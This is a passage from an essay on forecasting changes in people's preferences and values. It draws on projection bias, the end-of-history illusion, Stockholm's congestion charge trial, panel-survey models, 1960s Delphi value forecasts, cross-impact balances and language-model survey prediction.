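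$$u(c, s) = \frac{\tilde{u}(c, s \mid s') - \alpha\,u(c, s')}{1 - \alpha}.$$

Correcting with the right $\alpha$ of 0.5 turns the predictions of 7.5 and 7 back into 5 and 8. A rough guess would also do here, because any assumed $\alpha$ above 1/8 puts the car-free centre ahead. But the correction depends on people predicting the direction of the change correctly, and Loewenstein and colleagues mention a possible exception, where people seem to predict that they will get used to noise but tend to become more irritated by it. If the car-free centre filled up with late-night bars, the correction would make the forecast worse.

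The interviewer may also be able to reduce the bias before people make their predictions. Peter Ubel, Loewenstein and Christopher Jepson led healthy people to think carefully about adaptation, and found that their predictions about life with an illness sometimes moved closer to patients' reports afterwards. A survey of residents could likewise begin by asking how they got used to earlier changes in their street.

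### Do people expect too little change in themselves?

In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied how much people expect to change over a decade and how much they remember changing. The sample was more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, mostly recruited through the website of a French television programme about happiness. In the main design, the psychologists randomly assigned each participant to be a predictor or a reporter. Predictors filled in a questionnaire as they thought they would answer it ten years later, and reporters as they would have answered it ten years earlier. The psychologists then compared predictors of each age with reporters ten years older. For example, they compared the change that 30-year-olds expected by 40 with the change that 40-year-olds remembered since 30.

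People predicting how much they would change expected less change than people looking back remembered. This held for personality, for the importance people gave to ten basic values such as success and security, and for preferences (favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday, and best friend). The gap in values and preferences was smaller among older people but did not disappear. In a separate experiment with 170 people, one group said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while another said they would pay an average of $80 to see the band that had been their favourite ten years before.

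Critics objected that Quoidbach and his colleagues had compared predictions with memories and not with actual change. Jarrett (2013) made this point soon after publication in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*. The original article contains a partial answer. Quoidbach and his colleagues used data on 3,808 Americans who had completed a personality questionnaire twice, about nine years apart, for a long-running survey known as MIDUS. The two sets of answers had an agreement of 0.52, on a scale where 1 would mean no change. In the researchers' own sample, present personality had an agreement of 0.51 with remembered personality and 0.65 with predicted personality. Memories therefore seemed about right and predictions too stable. But the check covers only personality, and it compares French viewers with Americans who answered a different questionnaire. Answers nine years apart also differ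 partly because of random error, which makes actual change look larger than it was.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a subtler objection, which the science writer David Berreby explains. A person can expect to change without knowing how. Suppose each of her five favourites has a 40 per cent chance of changing within ten years. Her best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, so she predicts no changes, yet on average two will occur even though she has made no mistake. The same goes for ratings. If she rates her extraversion at 4 and thinks that 3 and 5 are equally likely in ten years, her best single prediction is still 4, although she is certain to move by one point.

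This objection doesn't apply to one of the follow-up studies. Quoidbach and his colleagues simply asked 1,163 people how much they had changed as a person over the past ten years, or would change over the next ten, and still found the gap. It doesn't apply to the concert prices either, because someone who is unsure whether she will still like a band can offer less for the ticket. But those prices were hypothetical, and people knew how their old favourite band had turned out but could only guess at the future of their current one.

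To settle the matter, researchers have to follow the same people over time. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used three waves of MIDUS, in which 2,390 adults rated their lives from 0 to 10 about every nine years. In the second wave, participants also predicted their rating in ten years' time. About 38 per cent predicted the right amount of change, 26 per cent too much and 36 per cent too little. Harris and Busseri concluded that most people were either accurate or expected too much change, contrary to the illusion. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. Busseri and Harris (2020) stood by their conclusion in a reply.

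Both sides could find support in the figures. Among people who were wrong, more expected too little change than too much, and many who expected no change did change. Yet the sample's average rating, which people expected to rise from 7.98 to 8.20, stayed almost level at 7.94 because individual rises and falls cancelled out, so the averages alone make people seem to overestimate change. In any case, satisfaction with life is not a preference or a value, so the longitudinal data do not show whether people foresee changes in their preferences or values. Neither side tested whether people can foresee the effect of a particular policy, which is what the council needs to know.

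### Asking people who have been through the change

The council could instead ask residents of a similar city that has already banned cars. In 2009, Daniel Gilbert, Matthew Killingsworth, Rebecca Eyre and Timothy Wilson published two experiments that tested this kind of forecast. In one, female students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's profile and photograph, while others knew only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. Those who knew only the other woman's rating predicted more accurately. The second experiment, on how students would react to a peer's evaluation of them, gave the same result. Participants nevertheless believed that information about the event itself would help them predict better.

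The experiments show that a stranger's report can be a better basis for prediction than one's own imagination, but the council would be using such reports to forecast the result of years of adaptation. A speed date lasts five minutes and presumably leaves a person's tastes much as they were. The students also came from the same university, so they were probably fairly alike.

Medical studies have compared what healthy people expect life with an illness to be like with what patients report. David Sackett and George Torrance found that healthy people expected a quality of life of 0.39 on chronic dialysis, while dialysis patients reported 0.56, on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health). If the patients are right, a healthy person predicting her own life on dialysis should trust their figure over hers. But patients may use the scale differently, rating their lives higher because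 they compare them with other patients' lives. Jonathan Baron and colleagues tested this by making the scale more precise, and the gap grew.

**Selection.** People who have been through a change are rarely a random sample, since some will have moved in or out because of it. Suppose that of every 100 people who lived in the other city's centre before its ban, 70 remain and 63 of those support the ban. A survey of those who remain would find 90 per cent support. Among the original 100, however, support could be anywhere from 63 per cent, if everyone who left opposes the ban, to 93 per cent, if everyone who left supports it. Newcomers should not be counted, because the council wants to know how its present residents would change. The other city may also have banned cars because its people were already unusually willing to give them up.

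Migration raises the same difficulty. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew cites research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi that suggests migrants' values shift towards those of their new society. Anyone considering a move could use this finding to forecast her own values. But most migrants chose to go, and someone who has always preferred to stay at home might adapt less.

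Researchers can avoid much of the selection problem by questioning the same people before and after. Jepson, Loewenstein and Ubel asked people waiting for a kidney to predict their quality of life a year later, with and without a transplant. After a year, those who had received a kidney reported a lower quality of life than they had predicted, and those still waiting reported a higher one. The study compared each person's report with her own prediction, so differences between the people in the two groups can't alone explain the result.

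### Paul's argument that some experiences cannot be valued in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that, for some major decisions, a person cannot know beforehand how much she will value the result. Pettigrew (2018) examines her argument at length in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes what a person values, and epistemically transformative if it teaches her something she could not have learned any other way. She illustrates the second with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has learned every physical fact about colour in a black-and-white room. When Mary steps outside and sees something red, she learns what red looks like. For some people, becoming a parent is both kinds of experience.

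Paul's argument runs as follows:

1. To choose rationally by working out expected utilities, a person must know the utility she assigns to each outcome.
2. The utility she assigns to being a parent depends partly on what being a parent is like for her.
3. If parenthood is epistemically transformative for her, she can't know what it is like until she is a parent.
4. So she can't know that utility when she has to choose, and can't make the choice rationally in this way.

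Pettigrew points out that the argument applies only to a demanding version of decision theory, in which a rational person must choose by thinking through her utilities. Other theorists require only that she choose the option with the highest expected utility, whatever her reasoning and even if she doesn't know why that option is best.

Pettigrew and several other philosophers also have a more direct reply. A person who is unsure whether it will rain assigns probabilities to rain and sunshine. If she is unsure how much she would value parenthood, she can assign probabilities to the possible values. In a simplified example, Pettigrew supposes that 10 per cent of parents value being a parent at 10, 60 per cent at 3 and 30 per cent at −12. Someone who knows this, and who is sure that her adoption application would succeed, can take the percentages as probabilities about herself. Her expected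 utility from being a parent is then

$$0.1 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 3 + 0.3 \times (-12) = -0.8.$$

If remaining childless scores 0 for her, she should not apply, even though 70 per cent of parents assign a positive value to being a parent. She reached this conclusion without knowing what parenthood is like, because she only needed to know how much people value it.

Paul accepts that a person can make this calculation but thinks that someone who decides by it is alienated from her own choice. In Paul's phrase, the person has let "Big Data" decide when she should have decided from her own point of view. Pettigrew answers that she is using the statistics as evidence about her own utilities, not adopting other people's values because she lacks the courage to act on her own. Paul proposes that the person instead ask whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like, for better or worse. Pettigrew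 finds this unsatisfactory because it tells the person to ignore everything else she cares about in the outcome.

The philosopher Sarah Moss objects instead that statistics often fail to give a person knowledge about herself. About 0.7 per cent of living people will die within a year, but someone who knows that Pettigrew is 35 can't conclude that he has a 0.7 per cent chance of dying, because the rate among 35-year-olds may be different. Similarly, the would-be parent may be single, over 40 and fond of silence, and the share who regret parenthood may be much higher than 30 per cent among people like her. Moss holds that a rational decision must rest on probabilities that amount to knowledge, which these statistics may not provide.

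Paul's worry about authenticity matters less for a council, because its members are choosing for thousands of other people and could not decide from each resident's point of view even if nobody's preferences changed. Moss's objection still applies fully, because the council has to decide whether its residents are more like those of Ljubljana or those of some suburb built for cars, and the forecast may depend on the answer. The council can act without being certain which comparison is right, provided that it makes a forecast under each plausible one and reports how much the forecasts differ.

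### Running a trial: Stockholm's congestion charge

A trial lets the council observe its own residents. The council measures their preferences, introduces the policy for a limited time, measures their preferences again, and then withdraws the policy or keeps it. Stockholm did this in 2006 with a charge on vehicles crossing into or out of the inner city. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) combines six surveys that asked how people would vote in a referendum on the charge.

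| Survey | Stage | Would vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Debate before the trial | 43% |
| 2005 | Shortly before the start | 34% |
| April 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| December 2007 | Charge in force again | 65% |
| 2010 | Charge established | 67% |
| 2011 | Charge established | 68% |

The trial began in January 2006 against the wishes of most residents. The city's mayor had promised before the 2002 election not to introduce road tolls, but her party gave way because it needed the Greens' support in national government. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22 per cent. The city then switched the charge off, and in a September referendum 53 per cent voted to keep it. The charge returned permanently in 2007, and by the time Eliasson was writing, every political party accepted it.

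These percentages leave out people who answered "don't know", whose share roughly doubled after the referendum. Among all respondents, support rose from 30 per cent in 2005 to 52 per cent in 2007, which is still a large change. Each survey used a new sample, so the results can't show which individuals changed. The surveys also covered somewhat different areas, but Eliasson compared the areas and found that this made little difference.

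Eliasson doubts that most of the rise in support came from people seeing the charge work. Belief in the charge's benefits grew only a little when it began, and by 2010 had fallen back to about its 2004 level, while support stayed high. Even among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion, the share in favour more than tripled from its lowest point. Self-interest also explains little of the change. Support rose in every group, including drivers who often paid the charge, where it went from 15 to 53 per cent.

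Several explanations remain. One is loss aversion, as with the resident described earlier who counts losses double. Another is that some fears, such as overcrowded trains, did not come true. Eliasson favours an account from social psychology, in which people judge an unfamiliar policy by associating it with something they already have views on. Before the trial, many saw the charge as a tax or an attack on drivers, and resented the broken promise. The referendum gave it legitimacy, and politicians then earmarked the revenue for a new motorway, which suggested that driving was acceptable after all. Press coverage also shifted at the same time as opinion, mainly through positive articles replacing neutral ones, according to *The development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial*.

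None of this establishes that residents came to want different things. They may have valued fairness and clean air all along and changed their minds about whether the charge served those values. Eliasson's comparisons by belief don't rule this out, because the surveys asked about congestion and not about legitimacy. In *Cities open up to traffic congestion charging*, an article from KTH, Stockholm's technical university, the transport researcher Maria Börjesson also describes a feedback loop in which people who like the charges are more willing to believe that they work, and vice versa.

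A trial is therefore better at showing how approval will change than why, and it can be misleading even about approval. In Stockholm, support rose another 12 points between the trial and the end of 2007, so a forecast based on the trial alone would have been too low. Residents also have less reason to adjust to a policy they know may end in a few months, and Eliasson cites research by Jens Schade and Markus Baum showing that people are more favourable to road charges they believe to be inevitable. Opinion may not follow the same course in other cities. Gothenburg introduced a charge in 2013, and opinion there was still evenly divided after a year, according to KTH.

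Switching off the charge could not return voters to the opinions they had held in 2005. By the time of the referendum, they had already lived with the charge for months. Surveys suggest that the charge would have lost if the referendum had taken place before the trial.

Stockholm's residents also misremembered how their views and behaviour had changed. In 2006, 29 per cent of voters said that they had become more positive during the year. In 2007, when researchers asked about the same year, only 13 per cent said so, although the share intending to vote yes had risen by 19 points. Residents' answers also implied that they had cut their car trips across the boundary by 5 to 10 per cent, when private trips had fallen by around 30 per cent. Asking people after a trial what they used to think therefore can't replace a survey taken before it.

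### Fitting a model of how experience shapes taste

A model can forecast preferences beyond the end of a trial. The modeller takes a function such as $U(c, s)$ from the habit models and uses data to estimate how experience, $s$, builds up and how it changes the value of each option. She then calculates $s$ and the resulting preferences under each policy.

If scores in the invented city change linearly as $s$ rises from 0 (no experience) to 1 (full adaptation), cars score $10 - 5s$ and the car-free centre scores $6 + 2s$. Residents start to prefer the car-free centre once $s$ passes 4/7. If they close half the remaining gap to full adaptation each year, $s$ is 0.5 after one year and they still prefer cars, by 7.5 to 7. After two years, $s$ is 0.75 and they prefer the car-free centre, by 7.5 to 6.25. If they close only a fifth of the gap each year, the reversal takes four years. In both cases,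 the ban would still be unpopular at the end of a one-year trial.

Before the Stockholm trial, planners forecast its effects with a standard transport model, which predicts journeys from their time and cost and assumes that tastes do not change. Traffic across the boundary during charging hours fell by 20 per cent, against a predicted 16 per cent, and public transport use rose by 4 to 5 per cent, against a predicted 6 per cent. Eliasson observes that the model predicted travellers' behaviour better than the travellers themselves did. This is some evidence against Bowles's warning that predictions will fail if economists ignore changing preferences, at least for large groups over a short period.

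The same approach failed for attitudes. Eliasson calculated how support would have changed if it had depended only on people's self-interest and their belief in the charge's effects, and found that these two factors explained only a small part of the rise in support. A modeller could therefore predict the traffic well and still be wrong about whether residents would want to keep the charge.

A model with changing tastes might do better, but it needs data from people who have already had the experience. Before a ban, every resident is at $s = 0$. The modeller has to estimate the rest of the curve from other cities or from people who have moved, which brings back the selection problem. She also has to assume the curve's shape between the observed points.

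Projection bias can also distort estimates of utility. Economists often estimate utilities from choices, and people make long-term choices, such as whether to buy a second car, partly by predicting their own tastes. If they underestimate how much their tastes will change, a model fitted to their purchases will reproduce the mistake. Loewenstein and colleagues give the example of habits. Someone who gets used to a higher standard of living should start modestly and spend more later. With projection bias, she spends too much early on, gets used to it, and then saves less than she had planned. An economist who assumed she had perfect foresight would conclude from her early spending that habit matters less to her than it does. To distinguish weak habits from projection bias, he would need other evidence, such as her predictions alongside her later reports. Designers of recommender systems face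 the same difficulty when they fit such models to users' clicks.

### What the forecast should report

Suppose the council's forecasters predict that residents will come to score cars at 5 and the car-free centre at 8. The council still doesn't know how far to trust these numbers, how residents' preferences would have changed without a ban, or whether any actual resident would give those scores.

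Forecasters should therefore give a range for a stated date. In the model above, lowering the rate of adaptation from a half to a fifth delays the reversal by two years, and the council may have no data that favour one rate over the other. If the results from self-predictions, reports from other cities and a trial differ, the spread between them is usually a better guide to the uncertainty than the statistical error of any one survey. If a method has a known bias, forecasters can also say whether the true value is probably higher or lower than its estimate.

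They also need a baseline, because preferences would change even if the cars stayed. The choice of starting point can matter a lot. In Stockholm, support for the charge rose by 34 points from 2005 to 2011, but by only 25 points from 2004, because the debate before the trial had pushed it down. Neither survey shows what opinion would have been in 2011 without a charge. Eliasson and a colleague, Carl Hamilton, came closer to an answer by comparing Stockholm with Helsinki and Lyon, which had no charge. Attitudes there resembled those in Stockholm before the trial, and experience of the charge was the only factor they found that could explain the difference between the cities.

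Finally, the forecast should show how residents differ. An average score of 8 for the car-free centre could mean that everyone scores it at 8, or that four-fifths score it at 9 and the rest at 4. In Stockholm, 68 per cent supported the charge in 2011, but nearly half of those who often paid it were still opposed. If we let residents of the invented city differ, a useful forecast might be that 50 to 70 per cent of present residents would prefer a car-free centre five years after a ban, compared with 30 to 40 per cent if the cars stayed, and that most remaining opponents would be people who drive to work.

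## Forecasting changes in the values of a whole society

A council planning five years ahead can survey most of the people it will affect, but a government deciding about nuclear power or household robots needs to forecast what its citizens will care about in thirty years. By then, many of today's adults will have died, and some of the citizens will be people who have not yet been born.

Adding up forecasts for individuals won't predict how a society's values will change, because people pick up values from one another. New values also appear. Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023) point out in *Value Change and Technological Design* that sustainability became a core value in the design of energy technologies only in the wake of the energy transition, so people designing a survey before then would probably not have asked about it.

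Old values can also acquire new meanings. People once thought of privacy largely in terms of space, such as a room of one's own, but now commonly associate it with data. Two surveys fifty years apart could find the same percentage of people calling privacy important, even though the respondents meant different things by it. Sometimes the product being evaluated creates the new meaning. De Wildt and Schweizer (2022), in *Exploring value change*, cite research on the "safe cigarette", which had a better filter and less nicotine. Being healthy had meant not smoking, but after this cigarette was introduced, it could mean smoking safe cigarettes. Anyone who judged the cigarette by this new meaning would have found little wrong with it.

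### Changed minds and changed populations

A society's values can also change without anybody changing their mind, because younger people replace older ones. Suppose that 30 per cent of a city's residents favour a car-free centre, and that over 25 years younger people replace 40 per cent of the population. If 70 per cent of the newcomers favour the scheme, and those who die or leave had the same views on average as those who stay, support rises to

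$$0.6 \times 30 + 0.4 \times 70 = 46 \text{ per cent.}$$

Support would also reach 46 per cent if the population stayed the same and 16 in every 100 residents began to support the idea. To distinguish these two histories, researchers need to interview the same people repeatedly.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used such interviews to compare two models of how a person $i$ answers a survey question at time $t$:

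$$y_{it} = y_{i,t-1} + v_{it} \qquad \text{and} \qquad y_{it} = U_i + v_{it}.$$

In the equation on the left, called active updating, she starts from her previous answer and adds whatever has influenced her since, $v_{it}$. Those influences carry over into all her later answers. In the equation on the right, called settled dispositions, she has a fixed tendency $U_i$, and current events push her away from it only temporarily.

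Three interviews are enough to distinguish the models. If changes last, her second answer predicts her third better than her first answer does. If they are temporary, her first and second answers predict the third equally well. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated

$$E(y_{i3}) = \alpha + \varphi\beta\,y_{i2} + (1-\varphi)\beta\,y_{i1},$$

where $\beta$ measures how predictable people's answers are overall, and $\varphi$ is the share of the prediction that comes from the second interview. A $\varphi$ of 0.5 fits settled dispositions, and values closer to 1 are evidence of updating.

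They applied the model to 183 items from the General Social Survey, which interviewed each panel of American adults three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. They found no evidence of lasting change on 75 of the items, and on the rest, few people seemed to have changed. For example, when interviewers asked whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion after rape, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all these changes had been temporary or mistaken, about 129 people would have repeated their new answer at the third interview. Since 147 did, only about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, showed signs of a lasting change.

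Many individuals changed their minds about gay marriage during those years, when leading politicians were also changing their positions. Attitudes to legalising marijuana had also shifted considerably, but mainly through cohort replacement, as younger generations succeeded older ones.

These results do not show that adults' values are fixed. If a different 1 per cent of people changed their minds every two years, 15 per cent would have done so after thirty years. The model also cannot detect a shift that moves everyone by the same amount, because the constant $\alpha$ absorbs it, and errors in recording answers make lasting change harder to find. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, found even stronger evidence for settled dispositions when they applied a different statistical method to more than 500 questions. *Change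 in personal culture over the life course* (2023) reports strong support for lasting change within individuals, though the changes are small compared with the stable differences between people. Adults probably change, but too slowly for a four-year panel to show much of it.

Which process is at work matters a great deal to an evaluator. If opponents of a ban come to like it, the council can say that the people it overruled later approved. If younger residents replace them, the opponents may die still opposed, and the approval comes from people who were children at the time of the decision or not yet born. The change is then not self-endorsing in the sense used so far, since nobody has come to endorse what they once rejected, and the council has to weigh one generation against another. A forecast of 46 per cent support doesn't distinguish between these cases unless the forecasters say whose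 support they are predicting.

Cohort replacement also provides the simplest forecast. A forecaster assumes that each generation keeps its present views and calculates the effect of births and deaths. Judging by Kiley and Vaisey's results, this method would have predicted much of the change in views on marijuana but missed much of the change in views on gay marriage. More elaborate methods should at least do better than this simple forecast.

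### An attempt from the 1960s

In 1965 and 1966, the philosophers Kurt Baier and Nicholas Rescher ran a project at the University of Pittsburgh to forecast how technology would affect American values by 2000. The Carnegie Corporation and IBM paid for it, and the resulting book, *Values and the Future*, appeared in 1969.

The project relied heavily on expert judgement, for reasons Rescher gives in *The Future as an Object of Research* (1967). Extrapolating trends would fail because science and technology were changing too fast, and nobody had a mathematical model of social change or even knew which variables it should contain. Experts might still notice a cause whose effects were only beginning to show. Rescher acknowledged that the tools for predicting changes in values were "sadly lacking".

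*Values and the Future*, a review of the book in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, describes the researchers' method. They listed 20 developments that seemed likely by 2000, including fertility control, household robots, personality-control drugs, controlled nuclear fusion and wide-band communications. They used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer a questionnaire several times and see the group's answers between rounds. They also ran a game in which two teams of planners divided resources among the technologies, one to maximise national output and the other to increase human freedom. Other players then took the roles of people living in 2000 and judged the resulting worlds. Those playing teenagers, the poor and the old chose the freer world more often than those playing housewives, the employed middle class or the cultural elite.

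The two teams of planners made surprisingly similar choices. *Reason*'s reviewer attributed this largely to the values they already shared, since the players came from places such as IBM, the RAND Corporation and Harvard. Dalkey and Rourke (1971), in *Experimental Assessment of Delphi Procedures with Group Value Judgments*, found that groups in Delphi surveys converged on questions of value about as much as on questions of fact. Agreement in such surveys has the same weakness, because a panel of like-minded people can converge on a mistake.

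Rescher's theory was that someone who really has a value is prepared to spend time, money or effort on it, so a value comes under pressure when people invest more or less in it than its benefits justify. He used his questionnaire to compile a list of values that would come under severe strain. Social accountability might rise, while individualism, property rights and personal liberty in general might decline.

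Later surveys allow only a rough check of Rescher's list. In 1972, according to Kiley and Vaisey, more than 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey had dropped the question. Here Americans came to want more personal liberty, contrary to the list. But this is only one question, and it measures attitudes to race as well as to liberty.

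A fairer test would use rankings of many values. Rokeach and Ball-Rokeach (1989), in *Stability and Change in American Value Priorities, 1968-1981*, analysed national surveys in which Americans ranked the same 18 values in 1968, 1971, 1974 and 1981. The surveys began at almost exactly the right time but ended nearly two decades before 2000. Rankings also record only relative importance, so they would not show whether people had come to care more about all 18 values.

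The wording of the forecasts also makes them hard to check. A prediction that liberty "might" decline can't be proved wrong, and Rescher's list named no survey question or amount of change by which to judge it. The forecasts also depended on new technologies, and by 2000 Americans had wide-band communications but not fusion power or a life span of 100 years.

### Stories about technology and morality

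In 2010, the philosophers Marianne Boenink, Tsjalling Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding proposed writing scenarios in which technology and moral views change together. Van Der Weij and colleagues describe three steps:

1. Describe the present moral landscape.
2. Work out what new controversies the technology could cause.
3. Imagine how people might settle them, and what they would value as a result.

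At present, guests assume that nobody is recording a conversation in a friend's living room. When the friend installs a voice assistant, a device that listens for spoken requests, some guests object, and the friend replies that it records only when he speaks to it. The dispute might end with a new rule of etiquette that hosts announce the device. Or guests might stop expecting privacy in a living room, in which case the device would have changed the standard by which they judge it.

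Such a story can alert designers to a problem before they build anything. But it gives no probability, so no one can score it as wrong if events take another course. Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend the method but report no test of it against later events. In the conference report *Changing Values, Changing Technologies*, Vetter (2021) records that two practitioners, Boenink and Olya Kudina, conceded that such methods do not settle which values are right, and that people using them risk projecting present values into the future.

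### Cross-impact balances

A writer can work through a few scenarios, but ten factors with two or three possible states each produce thousands of combinations. Cross-impact balances are a method for searching all of them. An expert judges how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, usually on a scale from −3 to +3, and a computer looks for combinations whose states are consistent with one another.

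The grid below covers three factors from the voice-assistant case: how strictly the state enforces privacy rules, how many privacy controls the devices have, and how much privacy matters to people. The numbers are invented, and each one is the influence of the row's factor on the column's factor.

| | Few controls | Many controls | Privacy matters little | Privacy matters a lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
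| Weak enforcement | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong enforcement | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Few controls | | | −2 | +2 |
| Many controls | | | +2 | −2 |
| Privacy matters little | 0 | 0 | | |
| Privacy matters a lot | −1 | +1 | | |

A combination is consistent if every factor is already in the state that the others favour most. One example combines weak enforcement, few controls and a public that cares a lot about privacy. "Few controls" gets +2 from weak enforcement and −1 from public concern, for a total of +1, while "many controls" totals −1, so the controls stay few. Few controls favour strong concern about privacy, which scores +2 against −2 for the alternative. Nothing in the grid influences enforcement, so it can stay weak, and the combination is consistent.

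If people cared little about privacy under the same conditions, the lack of controls would push them to care more, so this combination is unstable. Of the eight possible combinations, the only other consistent one is strong enforcement, many controls and little concern.

De Wildt and Schweizer used ten factors, which gave 5,184 combinations. They drew the influences between factors from the scientific literature and discussed doubtful ones with one expert on voice assistants and values. Twelve combinations were consistent, in two groups of six. In one group, the state enforces privacy rules moderately or strongly, devices have good privacy controls, and both privacy and "sociality", the responsibility that owners feel to tell visitors about the device, have low importance. In the other group, enforcement is weak and both values have high importance. Enforcement largely determines which group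 society ends up in. Their second case, on genetically altered mosquitoes for fighting malaria, had 36 consistent combinations in eight groups.

The results depend on the expert's numbers. In the small grid, if the expert had rated how strongly privacy concern pushes companies towards more controls at 3 instead of 1, no combination with weak enforcement would be consistent, and half of the predicted futures would disappear. Concern would lead companies to add controls, this would ease the concern, and companies would then drop the controls.

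The word "importance" can also mislead here. De Wildt and Schweizer treat a value as important when people associate many problems with it, so strong enforcement makes privacy less important by solving those problems. But people who no longer worry about privacy may value it as much as ever, just as people in a safe town may rarely think about burglary. An evaluator who took the forecast to mean that people would care less about privacy might conclude that the rules were no longer worth keeping, and repealing them would bring the problems back.

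De Wildt and Schweizer do not score their scenarios against later events, and they call such results suggestive at best. They think the method is better for explaining how values might change and for getting people to discuss it. The method can't discover values that the expert left out at the start, and it represents an average person, so it ignores how individuals influence one another. De Wildt and Ibo van de Poel have tried to model this influence with a simulation in which people negotiate over the moral problems that a technology causes. Vetter found the simulation illustrative but wondered what practical lessons anyone could draw from it.

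### Maps, texts and language models

In 2021, the philosopher John Danaher proposed a systematic study of future values, which he called axiological futurism. Part of the task is to map the value systems that a society could come to have, including ones that nobody holds now. This counters the habit of imagining future people as versions of ourselves, but there are too many possibilities to consider one by one. Just 18 values, the number in Rokeach's surveys, can be ranked in about 6.4 quadrillion ways, even if no value is added or changes its meaning. A researcher therefore needs a theory of which changes are likely, and has to assign probabilities to them before the predictions can be scored. Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra have since looked for mechanisms of change in case studies. They argue, for example, that technology can change how people see truth and trust by making them easier or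 harder to obtain.

Researchers can also look for changes in values in what people write. ValueMonitor, a tool that Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend, traces values in texts about a technology even where the texts don't name them. In *An unsupervised framework for tracing textual sources of moral change*, Ramezani, Zhu and colleagues (2021) tried to identify which news topics had changed moral attitudes, for example during the COVID-19 pandemic. However, how often a value appears in texts is an imperfect guide, since people may write most about privacy when they are losing it.

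*Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) checks its estimates against a 2013 Pew survey in which people in 40 countries judged the morality of eight topics, such as abortion. This tests whether attitudes can be measured from texts, not whether they can be predicted. *ProgressGym* (2024) could be used to test prediction, because it includes language models trained on texts from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. A forecaster could use the models up to the eighteenth century to predict the values of the nineteenth. Across these models, values mostly change gradually but sometimes shift abruptly or return to an earlier state, so extending a trend would sometimes fail badly. The texts also reflect the values of people who could write, which are not necessarily those of the whole society.

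The most direct approach is to ask a language model how people will answer a survey. *Llms, Virtual Users, and Bias* (2025) found that language models could predict answers without any survey data to learn from, though a conventional statistical method trained on larger datasets was slightly more accurate. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports that further training on survey results made predictions much better, even for groups, topics and survey rounds left out of the training data. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) compares exit polls from the 2024 American presidential election with models' predictions of how favourably voters saw the candidates.

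These studies compare predictions with real answers, which is an advantage over scenarios and maps. But even if a model was not trained on a survey round, it may have been trained on later texts that describe how opinion developed. Predicting a candidate's popularity is also very different from predicting a society's values a generation later. To test a forecast of values properly, researchers would have to publish it before the survey and then check whether it was more accurate than the simple projection from cohort replacement.

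Later surveys can check the forecast only for the course that society took, not for the baseline without the policy. Even a perfect score would therefore not confirm the forecast of the policy's effect.

### Designing for values nobody has predicted

If forecasts are this uncertain, designers can try to depend on them less. Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend introducing a technology on a small scale, monitoring how people's values develop throughout its life, and redesigning it when necessary.

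The small-scale introduction of Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in computer and camera, revealed an objection about privacy. People found the glasses intrusive even when they were not collecting information. Someone at dinner could feel uncomfortable just because her companion was wearing them. The objection concerned the shared space, so a designer who thought of privacy as control over data could have made the recording perfectly secure without addressing it. It is hard to say whether these people had acquired a new value or discovered what they had always meant by privacy, but the trial was useful in either case.

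A trial of this kind can't show what happens once a technology is widely used. A guest may resent the only pair of camera glasses in the room but hardly notice them when half the guests wear them, or she may find many pairs much worse than one. Values that spread between people may also develop differently in a large population, so the designers have to keep monitoring them.

Van Der Weij and colleagues also suggest designs that allow for changes in values. A product can be adaptable, like software with adjustable settings, or allow several uses without alteration, like a thermostat that people can also control by hand. It can also be "value robust", meaning good enough under several sets of values. They propose finding such a design by choosing the option with the best average score across those sets. In the invented city, cars average 7.5 across before-preferences and after-preferences,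 and the ban averages 7. But this ranking, too, depends on the arbitrary unit of the after-preferences. A council could avoid the problem by setting a minimum score for each set of preferences, though it might find that no option meets every minimum.

They recommend these strategies particularly for changes in values that come from outside the technology. If the technology causes the change, a designer who keeps adapting it to users' current values adopts whatever standard the technology has given them. With the safe cigarette, monitoring would have found satisfied customers. If a change undermines itself, constant redesign would repeat the cycle of banning cars and readmitting them. Adaptability keeps options open, but someone still has to decide when a change in values is a reason to use them.

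### When the forecast affects the outcome

People may also react to a forecast about themselves. Rescher gives the example of election forecasts, which may win extra votes for the predicted winner (the bandwagon effect) or for the rival (the underdog effect). Critics of value forecasting can object that predicting what people will value helps cause them to value it.

Let $f$ be the published forecast of the percentage of people who will favour a car-free centre, and $g(f)$ the percentage who do so after hearing it. The forecast is correct if $g(f) = f$. Suppose that people lean towards what they believe others will think, so that $g(f) = 30 + 0.4f$. Without a forecast, they guess that 25 per cent will be in favour, so 40 per cent are. If the forecasters publish 40, support rises to 46 and the forecast is wrong. If they publish 50, the forecast is correct, but only because they published it.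 Herbert Simon, whose work on elections Rescher cites, showed that a correct public forecast exists as long as opinion responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

More than one forecast of a city's values could prove accurate. If people follow the expected majority closely enough, a forecast that 20 per cent of residents will hold a value could lead 20 per cent to hold it, and a forecast of 80 per cent could lead 80 per cent to hold it. By picking one, the forecasters would be choosing the city's values.

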